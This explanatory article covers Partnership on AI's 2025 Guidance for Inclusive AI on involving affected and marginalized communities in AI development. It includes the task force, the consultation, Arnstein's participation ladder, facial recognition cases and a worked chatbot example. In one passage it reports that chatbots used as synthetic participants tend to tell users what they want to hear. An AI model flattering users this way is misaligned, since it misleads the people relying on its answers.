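# Partnership on AI's Guidance for Inclusive AI: Practicing Participatory Engagement

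## What the Guidance is and how it was developed

The *Guidance for Inclusive AI: Practicing Participatory Engagement* is a voluntary resource for companies that build AI systems and for deployers, the organisations that use such systems whether or not they built them. Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit, launched it in April 2025. It covers how a company can involve the people its systems affect, especially those from socially marginalized communities. The PDF edition for newcomers, *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), uses that term for people whose experience differs from the majority's because of structured inequality, for example of race, gender or disability. The resource also includes nine principles and an interactive tool that gives advice for specific kinds of project.

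PAI brings together academic, civil society, industry and media organisations. Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes it as "not a trade group or advocacy organization". Its early funding came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, and its bylaws require as many board members from nonprofit organisations as from companies. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* put the membership at 142 in mid-2026. The partner list in Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF.

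Partners do not have to follow the Guidance. Partnership on AI (PAI) lists adopting its recommendations as one way for partners to take part, alongside attending its meetings and joining its steering committees. An organisation needs the board's approval to join, and companies then make a yearly donation. In 2025, 53% of PAI's revenue came from corporations and 47% from philanthropy. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that no donor can tie to a program, and its directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. These rules guard against direct interference, but they do less to offset the incentive that corporate funding creates. Because PAI gets about half its revenue from companies, it has some reason to prefer advice that companies find acceptable, and the Guidance is advice to companies.

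### Engagement and user experience research

Participatory public engagement ("engagement") means involving the individuals, communities and organisations that an AI technology affects, directly or indirectly, in developing it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* distinguishes this from user experience research, the established industry practice of studying how people find and use a product. User experience researchers mostly study existing or likely users, and usually look for the average user. They also tend to start after engineers have largely finished the design or the product is on sale, when it may be too late for outsiders to change much.

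Park (2022) illustrates the difference in *Making AI Inclusive* with an example from British schools. In 2020 an algorithm determined UK students' A-level grades, the school-leaving results that universities there use to decide admission. The system's user was Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The students were "impacted non-users" because the algorithm affected them but they neither operated nor bought it. A researcher doing ordinary user research would have interviewed Ofqual officials and could have finished without meeting a student.

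The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. Partnership on AI (PAI) counts user experience and testing among the five purposes of engagement, so a company that runs ordinary product tests can fairly call them public engagement. PAI asks companies to seek out atypical users for these tests, including people whom the law treats as criminals, such as LGBTQIA+ people where same-sex relationships are illegal.

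### The white paper of 2022

The Guidance began with *Making AI Inclusive*, a white paper that Tina M. Park published on 20 July 2022. Park later led the Guidance as PAI's head of inclusive research and design. The paper drew on a review of earlier research and nearly 70 interviews with AI practitioners and researchers, data scientists, user experience researchers and other technologists. More than a third of these interviewees worked outside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada, an unusually wide geographic spread for this field. Supplementary interviews with advocates for social equity and diversity also informed the recommendations.

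PAI found interviewees through an open call to people who described themselves as already using participatory practices, so the interviews are good evidence of the obstacles willing practitioners face, but not of how common those practices are. Most interviewees said their interest came from a personal commitment to social equity. Park found that this commitment had an effect only where the employer backed it with material support, which for-profit companies often failed to give. Some interviewees were frustrated by the time they spent persuading managers that outside input was worth having at all.

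Park offered four principles as working assumptions for the field:

1. **All participation is labor, and companies should recognise it as such.** AI systems depend on data from the public, so Park counts any direct or indirect contribution to a system as participation. It follows that companies need to ask for consent, let people opt out and offer compensation to those who take part.
2. **Engagement must address power asymmetries.** Members of the public can rarely see proprietary information or drive a major decision, and communities with a history of exploitation have grounds to doubt that a company will take them seriously.
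3. **Inclusion can enter every stage of development.** Companies too often leave it to the end, and hand it to user experience researchers who may have no power to change the underlying model.
4. **Inclusion must go together with the other principles of responsible AI.** Transparency, for instance, achieves little if only engineers can read the documentation.

The three resulting recommendations were that companies should set aside time and resources for inclusive work, decide on an inclusion strategy before development begins, and train staff to see how inclusion fits with the rest of AI ethics. Park acknowledged that each has limits. If a team cannot act on what it hears, a larger budget may change little, and outsiders will probably see the exercise as "participant washing", in which a company exaggerates minimal public involvement to look more inclusive than it is. Smaller firms may lack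 the resources to draft and revise a strategy, and voluntary training does not reach staff who don't want to learn.

The white paper was deliberately not a step-by-step guide. Park observed that companies wanting such a guide had no "off-the-shelf" guidelines to use, and PAI set out to supply them in its next project.

### The Global Task Force for Inclusive AI

PAI convened the Global Task Force for Inclusive AI in 2023 to turn existing research into practices that development teams could easily adopt. Partnership on AI's *Global Task Force for Inclusive AI* also lists policy aims, including answering the call for public involvement in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and helping developers engage citizens as they implement the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

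Park's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists 18 members. Six came from large companies: two from IBM Research and one each from Google Research, Apple, Intel Labs and eBay. Another, Stephen Rockwell, founded HumanServices.AI. Three were academics, at Carnegie Mellon University, the London School of Economics and the Minderoo Centre. The other eight had ties to civil society and similar bodies: two to Data & Society, a research institute, and one each to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Data Tank, Coworker.org, the De|Center, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media and the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, all PAI partners in 2025, had nobody on the list.

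PAI chose people with long experience of engagement in corporate settings. It left out members of newly formed responsible AI or participatory engagement teams because it wanted to base its recommendations on things companies had already tried. This makes the advice more practical, but also biases it towards what companies have so far been willing to tolerate. The academics and advocates partly offset this bias, since PAI looked for people who had both criticised existing practice and worked on alternatives.

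Park states that PAI funded the entire initiative, including staff time, travel and fees for eligible members. Park also discloses that the MacArthur Foundation provided the venue and meals for one working session, and that Google provided travel support so that PAI staff and task force members could host a workshop in 2024.

PAI acknowledges as a limitation that every member of the task force works professionally in AI or digital technology. Technology companies recognise them as experts, and they earn more than a living wage while they think about these questions. Many of the people companies would approach for engagement have neither advantage. PAI points out that most members identify as belonging to a socially marginalized group and work in active partnership with their communities. This partly addresses the limitation, but a researcher who uses a wheelchair, for example, may know more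 than colleagues about inaccessible products and still know little about being poor. PAI makes a similar point in its edition for newcomers about companies that consult their own employees instead of outsiders. It says staff groups "may have limited insights" into a wider community because of differences in class and education.

### The draft and the consultation

The task force's first text had a different title, *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*. Partnership on AI's announcement of it is dated 17 September 2024. The text had three parts: advice on what to do and what to avoid ("guidance and guardrails"), a survey of AI tools for engagement, and background on the project.

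In the announcement, Partnership on AI's *Stakeholder Engagement for Responsible AI*, PAI asked for comments from AI developers in commercial settings, from marginalized communities and other people whom technology affects, from civil society, and from the companies and public agencies that deploy AI on a large scale. It put five questions to them:

- How could the advice for each use case be more descriptive, so that readers could act on it?
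- Were any common use cases missing?
- Were there further significant harms to marginalized people that the text should discuss?
- How would readers apply the guidelines in their own work?
- What format would make the final resource easy to use often?

The comment form, Partnership on AI's *Public Comment*, added pointed questions about the AI tools, including which features were "antithetical to the aims of stakeholder engagement".

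PAI also tested the draft in person at a workshop during the 2024 meeting of CSCW, an academic conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Participants could apply it to scenarios that some of them presented in short talks. The call for participation, *Practicing Inclusivity in AI*, welcomed position papers that questioned whether engagement was workable in realistic circumstances. One of its themes was how well-meant guidance might cause harm if misused. The discussion ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it. Separate virtual feedback sessions took place at Google Research.

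The acknowledgements name 12 people from the workshop, seven from the Google sessions, five who commented online and four external reviewers. Park notes that other participants preferred to stay anonymous, so the true numbers are higher. Google is prominent in this record through its seat on the task force, the feedback sessions and the travel funding. Marginalized communities are less visible. The workshop call invited grassroots organizers, but they had to apply, register and attend an academic conference in person. PAI hoped the consultation would make up for having a task force of professionals, but it probably did so less than PAI intended.

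### What changed between draft and final

PAI published the names of commenters but not their comments, so readers can only infer the consultation's effect by comparing the draft with the final version. The draft, *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*, organized its advice around six use cases, according to its contents page. The final tool, *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, has five "engagement objectives".

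| Draft, September 2024 | Final, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Study of (new) market needs | Market study |
| User data collection and data enrichment | Data collection and enrichment |
| Risk and failure assessments | Risk and failure assessments |
| User experience and beta testing | User experience and testing |
| Expert feedback and guidance | No separate objective |
| Engagement process design | No separate objective |
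| No separate use case | Oversight |

Four of the draft's six use cases carried over almost unchanged. The other two lost their own headings, but PAI now advises companies that they may consult experts at every stage of development, and it recommends asking outsiders to help design the engagement as one practice among many. PAI also added oversight, in which people outside the product team monitor a system already in use. For example, a community panel might help a company understand emerging problems or rule on harms that users report. None of the draft's use cases had oversight as its stated purpose. PAI also replaced the term "stakeholder engagement" with "public engagement".

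The final Guidance keeps the draft's section on AI tools, nearly word for word where the two versions can be compared. The section covers four kinds of tool: software that summarises interviews and other material, synthetic participants, synthetic data, and platforms that survey a thousand people or more at once. Synthetic participants are chatbots that imitate a person or group with given characteristics, so that a researcher can interview them instead of the people. The draft page, Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Participants & Facilitators (AI Agents)*, has nearly the same description as the final version, though the final heading uses the term "AI Chatbots".

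The final text of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* accepts that a team might use chatbots as synthetic participants to test its interview questions, train nervous beginners or get a first overview of an unfamiliar group. Its objections to going further vary in strength. Chatbots of the time tended to tell users what they wanted to hear and reproduced the average person better than the outlier, but better models may reduce both faults. A more durable objection is that companies engage the public partly to discover experiences that nobody has yet documented, and a chatbot built from existing records is a poor place to look for them.

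Partnership on AI is similarly wary of large survey platforms. They can reach people on roughly the scale of the technology, and they reveal patterns that a small focus group would miss. But the host chooses the topic and the wording, and can present a large response as broad agreement with a plan it already had, which PAI also calls participant washing.

### The date of publication

Sources disagree about when the Guidance came out. Digital Government Hub, an online catalogue, dates Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* to 2024, but that is the year of the draft. An earlier version of the catalogue entry described Partnership on AI's *Draft Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI*, and someone probably updated the description without changing the year.

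Partnership on AI (PAI) launched the final version of the Guidance on 16 April 2025, and its announcement invited readers to a webinar on 20 May. In the announcement, Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said the work had taken two years, which is consistent with the task force starting in 2023.

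## The principles, and how much power participants get

The Guidance is based on nine principles, most of them warnings about how engagement can fail or do damage. Under each one, Partnership on AI lists assumptions companies should avoid and examples of better practice. Several of the principles concern the imbalance of power between companies and the public, a theme of the 2022 white paper.

### Coercion, exploitation and harmful products

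Partnership on AI starts from the view that public participation "is not intrinsically 'good' and can be coercive". Organizers have exploited marginalized participants' ideas and used public collaborations to make themselves look ethical. Even when nobody intends to pressure them, participants may feel they have to support whatever the company suggests. Employees who take part, for example, may hold back criticism because they fear for their jobs. Partnership on AI therefore tells companies not to assume that people will feel free to criticize. It also tells them to assess how the engagement might harm participants, and to agree internally on how they may use the findings, before recruiting anyone.

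Participant washing also exploits people, because the company uses their credibility. In the interactive tool, Partnership on AI lists participants' fear of it as a common challenge. It advises companies to get explicit permission before using anyone's involvement to promote the company's image.

Some products would hurt people even if they worked exactly as designed. Partnership on AI's examples include AI tools used to kill in war, tools for making pornographic deepfakes, and constant surveillance through facial recognition. PAI considers it wrong to involve people in designing a product that will harm them, because their advice could make the harm more effective. Companies should not assume that significant harm is unlikely just because nobody intends it. The framework's most demanding action is that companies should have a clear process for responding if participants identify "clear and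 direct harms" from a successful product, and the options should include withdrawing from the project.

### Who takes part, and for whom they speak

A company that opens its process to the public tends to attract people who already have ties to it, such as other technical professionals. Staff also recruit through their own networks, so a homogeneous team will probably recruit a homogeneous group of participants. To counter this, Partnership on AI recommends "design from the margins", which means starting with the people most exposed to harm instead of the average user. It refers readers to a 2022 guidebook that applies the method throughout development.

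The tool turns this into recruitment advice. A company should prioritize unusual users who are more likely to be directly harmed, recruit people who do not use the product but are affected by it, and include open critics of the company or of AI. If one person's experience does not fit the rest, the team should check whether it points to an important edge case before setting it aside.

PAI argues that a representative sample is not best for every engagement. A few people at high risk can reveal a danger that a survey of average users would miss, but they cannot show how common it is, so PAI advises companies to check such findings against other studies before generalising from them.

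Another principle is that companies should treat a community neither as having a single view nor as a loose collection of individuals. Membership alone does not give a participant authority to speak for a group. When members disagree, Partnership on AI recommends asking more questions. It also recommends describing members as community leaders do. These recommendations can conflict, because leaders may overlook the people with the least standing in their community. Design from the margins would then favour hearing from those people directly.

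### The burden on participants and the skills of staff

PAI wants companies to meet participants "where they are", without assuming that everyone speaks English, is able-bodied, has a stable internet connection or can meet deadlines they weren't told about in advance. A company might pay for a room at a community centre that is easy for participants to reach, or hire a sign language interpreter for a video call.

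Even well-supported participation takes effort, and the public should not have to take part to protect its own rights. Partnership on AI calls the drain on people's time, energy and resources when companies repeatedly ask for their insights "participation fatigue." People also tire of retelling painful experiences, such as poverty or assault. Companies should not assume that outsiders are responsible for telling them what harm their systems might do. Developers should first read the existing research and fix the problems it describes, so that participants are not asked to explain them again.

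Two further principles concern trust and training. PAI thinks that discussions with mistrustful participants can be valuable as long as those participants stay involved, and that even useful engagement may not build trust. It advises companies to work with their harshest critics and to tell participants which suggestions the company will not adopt. Staff need training in engagement methods and in the history of the communities they approach, because running a discussion between unequal parties takes skill as well as good intentions.

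The remaining principle is that no single method suits every case. A company should choose its approach to fit the question and the people involved, and plan to work with several groups. PAI concedes that fully empowering marginalized participants, even at the developer's expense, "may not be an option", since it takes more resources and a commitment to change how the organisation makes decisions. It tells companies to work out how much decision-making their leaders will realistically support.

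### What participants can decide

Partnership on AI writes that in an ideal world, affected communities would have the authority to reject harmful technologies, but that "these are not our current circumstances".

According to the edition for newcomers, the sponsor (the person, team or company seeking the public's input) can start or end an engagement at any time. The sponsor also keeps control of the resulting data and insights, "to use as they see fit". Participants can choose whether and when to take part, but they may have little or no control over how the sponsor interprets and applies what they contribute. Partnership on AI is describing the usual arrangement here. Elsewhere it recommends some limits, such as having companies stop other internal teams from reusing participants' data without consent.

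Companies planning an engagement also receive a set of guiding questions, three of which deal with authority over decisions:

- To what extent can participants determine what the company builds or deploys?
- Can they veto a product or a change to it?
- Can they change the engagement process while it is under way?

These are the right questions, but PAI does not require any particular answer. A company could answer "not at all" to the first and "no" to the other two and still follow the planning method.

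### Two scales of participation

The best-known scale for judging such arrangements is in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal program for poor urban neighbourhoods. Her article drew on that program, urban renewal and anti-poverty work to define eight rungs, with citizens having more power over the outcome on each higher rung.

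| Rungs | Arnstein's label | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation; 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials, who use the exercise to "educate" or "cure" participants |
| 3. Informing; 4. Consultation; 5. Placation | Tokenism | Officials, though citizens may receive information, give opinions or advise |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Both sides, through negotiation |
| 7. Delegated power; 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens, through a dominant say over a plan or full management of a program |

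At the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder, neither side can change the agreed ground rules alone, so an engagement that the sponsor can end whenever it likes is not a partnership. Arnstein treated a citizen veto as one form of delegated power, so a company that granted one would stand near the top of the ladder. The Guidance allows for the upper rungs, but a company can follow it without rising above consultation or placation.

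Arnstein's evidence also gives some reason to doubt that companies will voluntarily give participants more power. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one did so because citizens angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff. The Guidance depends on sponsors choosing to share power, with no equivalent pressure on them to do so.

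*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapts ideas of this kind to AI. On its scale, designers can consult people, include them in deliberation, collaborate with them, or let them own the process. The paper applies these four modes to four aspects of a project: why it involves people, which decisions are open to them, who takes part, and in what form. A project can therefore score high on one aspect and low on another. PAI's definition of engagement, in the edition for business leaders, covers "consultation, collaboration, and co-creation". Including co-creation takes the definition well beyond consultation, but not as far as ownership.

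In practice, projects have given participants less power. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. Every project let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or objectives, and only eight involved them to help shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. None of the 80 let participants rule out AI as a solution.

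That last result is partly due to how the researchers chose their papers. They looked for published accounts of AI design, and a project that participants had stopped would be unlikely to produce one. The papers also cover research only up to 2023 and provide little evidence about commercial products today. The interviews show the same pattern more directly. The people in charge were often willing to discuss how to deploy AI, but not whether to deploy it.

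Delgado and colleagues do not claim that participants should own every project. One of their interviewees pointed out that people "have a life to live" and cannot attend every decision. PAI raises the same concern about fatigue, but it is a stronger argument against constant involvement than against a veto. A panel with a veto could leave most of the design work to the company, if it had enough information to know when to object.

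### Does consultation make bad decisions look legitimate?

Critics argue that consultation without power can do harm. Arnstein wrote that it lets powerholders claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises a more recent version of the argument by Sloane and co-authors, in which participatory methods serve designers at participants' expense, and describes the result as manufactured consent "for decisions made undemocratically". PAI knew this criticism well. Its task force included Emanuel Moss, who co-wrote an earlier paper with Sloane on the limits of participation in machine learning. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a similar objection, placing user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder when they give people no enforceable influence.

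In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) use the term "legibility trap" to explain why this keeps happening even when officials are sincere. An institution can account only for the participation it has recorded. It usually sets the categories for that record in advance, and the most serious challenges, such as a demand not to deploy a system at all, do not fit them.

Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from three US cases, one of which involved a screening tool that scores families for risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county reported six project-specific meetings as evidence of community engagement. An evaluation named agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as stakeholders, but families whom the tool scores did not appear as participants in any of the documents. This is good evidence that an official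 record can make engagement look broader than it was. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and all three concern public agencies, whereas the Guidance is for companies.

PAI responds to the objection by asking companies to tell participants openly what they can and cannot change, look for decisions on which they could give way, and be ready to withdraw a project that would do harm. Being open about the limits answers the charge of deception, because people who know them can decide whether taking part is worth their time, but it does not give participants any more power. The tool also recommends that companies set these limits in internal discussions, which is close to the advance filtering that Pandey and Saxena criticise. PAI partly makes up for this by asking companies to leave room for "out of scope" discussion and to let product teams return to earlier stages of development,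 though the sponsor still decides what to do with anything it hears.

Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, Arnstein reported, Model Cities planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare checks, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Whether weak engagement is better than none depends largely on what it replaces. It may catch a mistake like Denver's if the company would otherwise have asked nobody, but it may leave the community worse off if the company uses it to prevent a regulation or a refusal.

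### The case of facial recognition

Facial recognition for police cameras is a hard test of the Guidance, partly because PAI's materials treat the technology inconsistently. PAI names constant surveillance through facial recognition as a threat to people's autonomy. Yet in the tool, it lists image recognition among narrow-purpose models, "for which there is a lower potential for harm across contexts". A team working on face matching would probably choose this category. Such a system may well have few uses, but it can still do serious harm in one of them.

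Suppose the team follows the rest of the advice and recruits people likely to appear on watch lists, along with passers-by whom the cameras would scan. Some ask for equal accuracy across racial groups or faster deletion of images, and the company can act on those requests. Others say that nobody should build the product. Greater accuracy would not address their objection, because PAI's principle covers harm from products that succeed. But the company judges whether the harm is "clear and direct", and it has a financial interest in the answer.

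The principle is also partly circular. PAI tells companies not to involve people in designing products that will harm them, but a company may need to consult those people to learn that a product is harmful. It can avoid this problem by asking them whether to build the product before asking how. The guidance allows for this, since its reasons for engagement include finding out when AI "is not the best approach".

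Axon, which makes police body cameras, has already faced this decision. Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that in 2019 the company's independent board found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras and was especially concerned that it performed unequally across race and gender. The board called on Axon not to develop face matching, and Axon agreed. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a live test of Axon cameras that check faces against a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, according to the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* in Daily Excelsior. A former chair of the board objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

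In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), described the 2019 decision as a pause, made because the technology "was not ready for responsible use". The board was a panel of experts, so this was not public engagement in PAI's sense. But it shows that the grounds for a refusal matter, because an objection about accuracy lapses once the company considers the system accurate enough, and an objection to surveillance itself would remain. In Edmonton, the outside check came from a regulator. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had not obtained approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

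People under surveillance may lose even when an elected body makes the decision. Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. In September 2020 the council heard opponents and then voted to extend it. Tawana Petty, an organizer, testified that the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A council member defended the extension by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as a preference it could outweigh. Their evidence is a local broadcaster's report, which may not cover the whole debate. Council members who vote against an objection also haven't necessarily ignored it. Detroit's voters could at least remove those council members, but they have no such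 power over a company that makes the same choice.

Of the cases in the study, Oakland, California, comes closest to having a binding check. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the city's partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal established in advance by law, an oversight body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the institution, and yearly review. But the commission only advises, and the council holds the power to refuse. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the volunteers requested.

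A company could copy part of this arrangement by contract. It could grant an outside panel a veto before development starts, pay for the panel's own technical advisers and give up the right to change the terms alone. PAI invites companies to consider the first step when it asks about veto power, but they can decline.

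## How to plan an engagement: actors, questions and the interactive tool

A company that wants to involve the public has to decide who will run the engagement, whom to invite and what it can offer them. Most of the advice on these decisions is in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI For Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, a booklet with a map of the people involved and a list of questions to settle in advance.

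### Who runs an engagement

PAI divides sponsors into six groups according to their job in the company.

| Sponsor | Examples | Part in the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational leaders | Executives, board members, investors | Set priorities and budgets, but seldom design the engagement |
| Compliance | Legal, policy, and trust and safety teams | Shape company-wide rules; face tighter limits on what they can tell participants |
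| Reputation and public relations | Marketing and corporate diversity teams | Sometimes help with the design; can raise or lower its priority |
| Product development | Engineers, designers, product managers | Often run it; may have more say over their own product |
| Product-centric capabilities | Accessibility, privacy and quality assurance teams | Run it or advise; some can force a change, others can only suggest one |
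| Product-agnostic research | Responsible AI teams, research and development | Run it or advise; less likely than the others to have the authority to change a product |

The people with the most authority have the least contact with the public. Leaders decide how much funding an engagement gets, and they respond to shareholders, markets and regulators. Responsible AI teams may be the company's experts on engagement, but they often cannot change a product. Partnership on AI lists participants' insights as an influence on only two of the six groups, the product-centric and product-agnostic teams, and some of those teams can only advise. A participant could spend an afternoon with a researcher who cannot act on anything they discuss. A sensible precaution is to find out who can approve changes and get that person's commitment before recruiting participants.

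### Whom to invite

Participants fall into three categories, depending mainly on how close they are to the sponsor:

- **Internal audiences** have a tie to the company but work outside the sponsoring team. They include staff groups based on a shared identity, informal reading groups, unions of technology workers, and employees' friends and family.
- **Intermediaries** are outside experts or organisations that know both the technology and an affected community, such as academics, consultants and research institutes.
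- **Impacted communities** are people outside the company who have lived experience of the issues and are likely to bear risk or harm from the system. Some belong to a union or a civil rights group, and others have no organisation behind them.

This map shows a trade-off. Employees are easy to reach, and product teams readily adopt their ideas, partly because staff may know the decision-makers. But employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and friends and relatives have a similar reason to be tactful. People in impacted communities know most about the harm but have the weakest connection to decision-makers. Many need the money or lack the time to take part, and some distrust technology companies because of their own experience or stories they have heard.

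Participants have more influence over a company when they are organised. The NAACP, a US civil rights group, can put public pressure on a company that ignores its advice, while a lone participant has only personal influence. A formal tie to the company does not guarantee influence. PAI classes a union of contractors as an internal audience, but its members may never deal with the company outside the engagement and may have no leverage over it.

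Intermediaries can connect companies with communities, but they have their own interests. They can influence which community members the company invites. Academics may hope for company funding, or want to publish findings that the company considers confidential. PAI's examples of civil society intermediaries are PAI itself and four organisations that had members on its task force, so a company that relied on these examples would mostly be consulting contributors to the Guidance.

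A company can consult more than one category. It can try out its plans on employees, ask intermediaries to improve them and then hear from the people at risk. The trade-off is most harmful when a company consults only its own employees because they were quick and agreeable.

### The five parts of planning

PAI breaks planning into five parts: incentives and risks, key actors, organisational capacity, the relationship with participants, and assessment of the overall process. It expects companies to adjust the plan as they learn more. Each part consists mainly of questions for the company to answer.

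To understand the incentives, a team should ask who is pushing for the engagement and whether it is an official objective or one employee's personal goal. An engagement that depends on one employee may end when that person changes jobs. The company may also have a reason to avoid looking for harms. According to Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, once participants reveal a serious harm, the company has to address it and can no longer claim "plausible deniability".

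Planning an engagement also includes deciding how to pay participants. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Business Leaders* supports paying them because a company may profit directly from a better product, while the people who helped may not. PAI asks whether participants will gain materially if the product succeeds, which could mean more than a fee for attending. The interactive tool, *Custom Guidance for Developers and Deployers Experienced with Public Engagement*, includes the option of a "data dividend" for people who contribute to a dataset. PAI recommends financial compensation but suggests no rates, so a company could follow the advice and still pay very little.

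The main questions about key actors are who sets the criteria for including or excluding people, and whether participants can see those criteria. The company also needs to know what kind of knowledge it wants. A researcher may be the best person to describe a pattern across a group, but someone who uses a screen reader every day will know more about whether a new interface works with one.

Organisational capacity covers the money for interpreters, childcare, travel and internet access, and whether staff may adjust their hours to suit participants. It also covers whether people can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and whether they can own the data the engagement produces, which the sponsor usually controls. A non-disclosure agreement protects an unreleased product, but it could also stop participants from warning their neighbours about a danger they found while testing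 it. A narrower agreement could cover technical details and release dates and leave people free to discuss harms. PAI also asks whether the company has policies to protect participants who go public.

When defining the relationship, the company has to decide whether participants can veto anything and whether they can withdraw consent for the use of their contributions, even after the engagement ends. A company can delete an interview recording, but removing the recording's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. An honest consent form would explain when withdrawal stops being fully effective. PAI also asks whose interests the arrangement protects, and whether participants could suffer if others learned they had worked with the company.

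The last part, assessment, is largely about reporting back to participants. PAI asks how often they will receive updates, whether anyone will tell them when the project is finished, and whether they can correct the company's account of what they said. Letting them make corrections requires little of the company.

The company also needs people who can analyse what it has heard. Partnership on AI's *Emerging Technology for Public Engagement* accepts using a language model to summarise interview transcripts, but warns against treating the summary as analysis, because it takes human judgement to tell an outlier that matters from one that doesn't. Newer models may be better at this, but a team that reads only summaries will still struggle to notice what the summaries left out.

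### How the tool works

The tool's user chooses a type of model and a purpose for the engagement. PAI defines three model types:

- A **specialized narrow-purpose model** does one well-defined task, such as recommending products or detecting fraud.
- An **advanced narrow- or general-purpose model** either works in many contexts, as ChatGPT does, or does a single task that is easy to misuse, such as imitating a voice.
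- A **customized pretrained model** is an existing advanced model that another organisation or team has fine-tuned, or trained further, for a narrower job.

A model can fit more than one type because it needs to meet only some of the criteria. The tool's examples are dated and include GPT-4 and Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024. The tool has no separate type for agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, although Partnership on AI expects engagement to be particularly important for them.

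The user then picks one of five objectives. A market study explores what people want, and whether they need AI at all. Data collection and enrichment involves people who volunteer their data and workers who label it. A content filter, for example, needs labellers who know which words count as obscene in their region. In a risk and failure assessment, people unfamiliar with the project try to make a prototype fail or cause harm. This might be a "red-teaming" exercise, in which they attack the system, or a "bug bounty", which rewards users for reporting its weaknesses. The other two objectives are user experience and testing, and oversight after release.

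The interactive tool has a separate output for each of the fifteen combinations of model type and objective. Each output lists common challenges and recommended practices for the five parts of planning. The outputs offer little help in choosing an activity, but PAI describes ten activities elsewhere, including focus groups, listening tours and diary studies, in which people use a product for an extended period and note what happens.

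### A worked case: a customer service chatbot

Partnership on AI gives customer service chatbots as an example of customized pretrained models. It also uses them to show how AI can affect people without their knowledge. A customer may not realise that an AI is making decisions that could escalate a complaint or deny them service.

The 2024 draft had a risk assessment scenario that the final tool lacks. In Partnership on AI's *Use Case* (2024), a team in a sub-Saharan country has built a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence and wants to know, before launch, how survivors might be harmed by using it on their phones.

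In a different, invented case, an energy supplier has fine-tuned a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about bills, debts and disconnection, and wants a risk and failure assessment. The challenges and recommendations, however, come from the output of Partnership on AI's interactive tool for this combination.

**Incentives and risks.** PAI expects fear of bad publicity, friction between teams and leaders who are unfamiliar with engagement. Testers also need an early version of the product, and sharing it exposes the company to risk. PAI recommends agreeing on the purpose with leaders, training staff, discussing the team's biases and deciding in advance what participants can change. The supplier's managers agree that the findings can delay the launch and change the rules for passing a customer to a human, but they rule out replacing the underlying model.

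**Key actors.** Companies tend to keep recruiting the same experts, and other people may think the topic is outside their expertise. PAI recommends designing from the margins, publishing the selection criteria and looking beyond elite universities for expertise. The supplier's usual security consultants could trick the chatbot into revealing account details, but they might not notice that a polite, incorrect answer about disconnection could leave someone's breathing equipment without power. The supplier therefore recruits customers in debt, people who rely on medical equipment at home, and relatives who live with them but don't hold the account. A debt advice charity acts as intermediary.

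**Organisational capacity.** Participants may lack the resources to attend, and engineers may not know what to do with non-technical feedback. PAI recommends accessible venues, several ways to give feedback (such as voice recordings), and working with participants to define the categories of harm. The supplier lists privacy leaks and incorrect bills as harms. Participants add that the chatbot could talk people into repayments they can't afford. The charity helps turn this concern into a rule that the chatbot must pass every request for a repayment plan to a trained adviser.

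Participants may be afraid to criticise the company, especially if they owe it money. PAI recommends paying them, giving them whistleblower protections and someone to contact with concerns, and letting them leave at any time. If they need more protection, an intermediary such as a charity can run the sessions and pass on the findings without names. The intermediary should also handle the payments, because a credit on a customer's energy account, for example, would show the company who took part.

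**Assessment.** Some testers want a human to handle every conversation about debt, while others find it less humiliating to tell a machine. PAI lists opposing feedback as a challenge but offers little advice beyond setting criteria for decisions, training staff in data analysis and consulting intermediaries. The supplier decides to let each customer choose.

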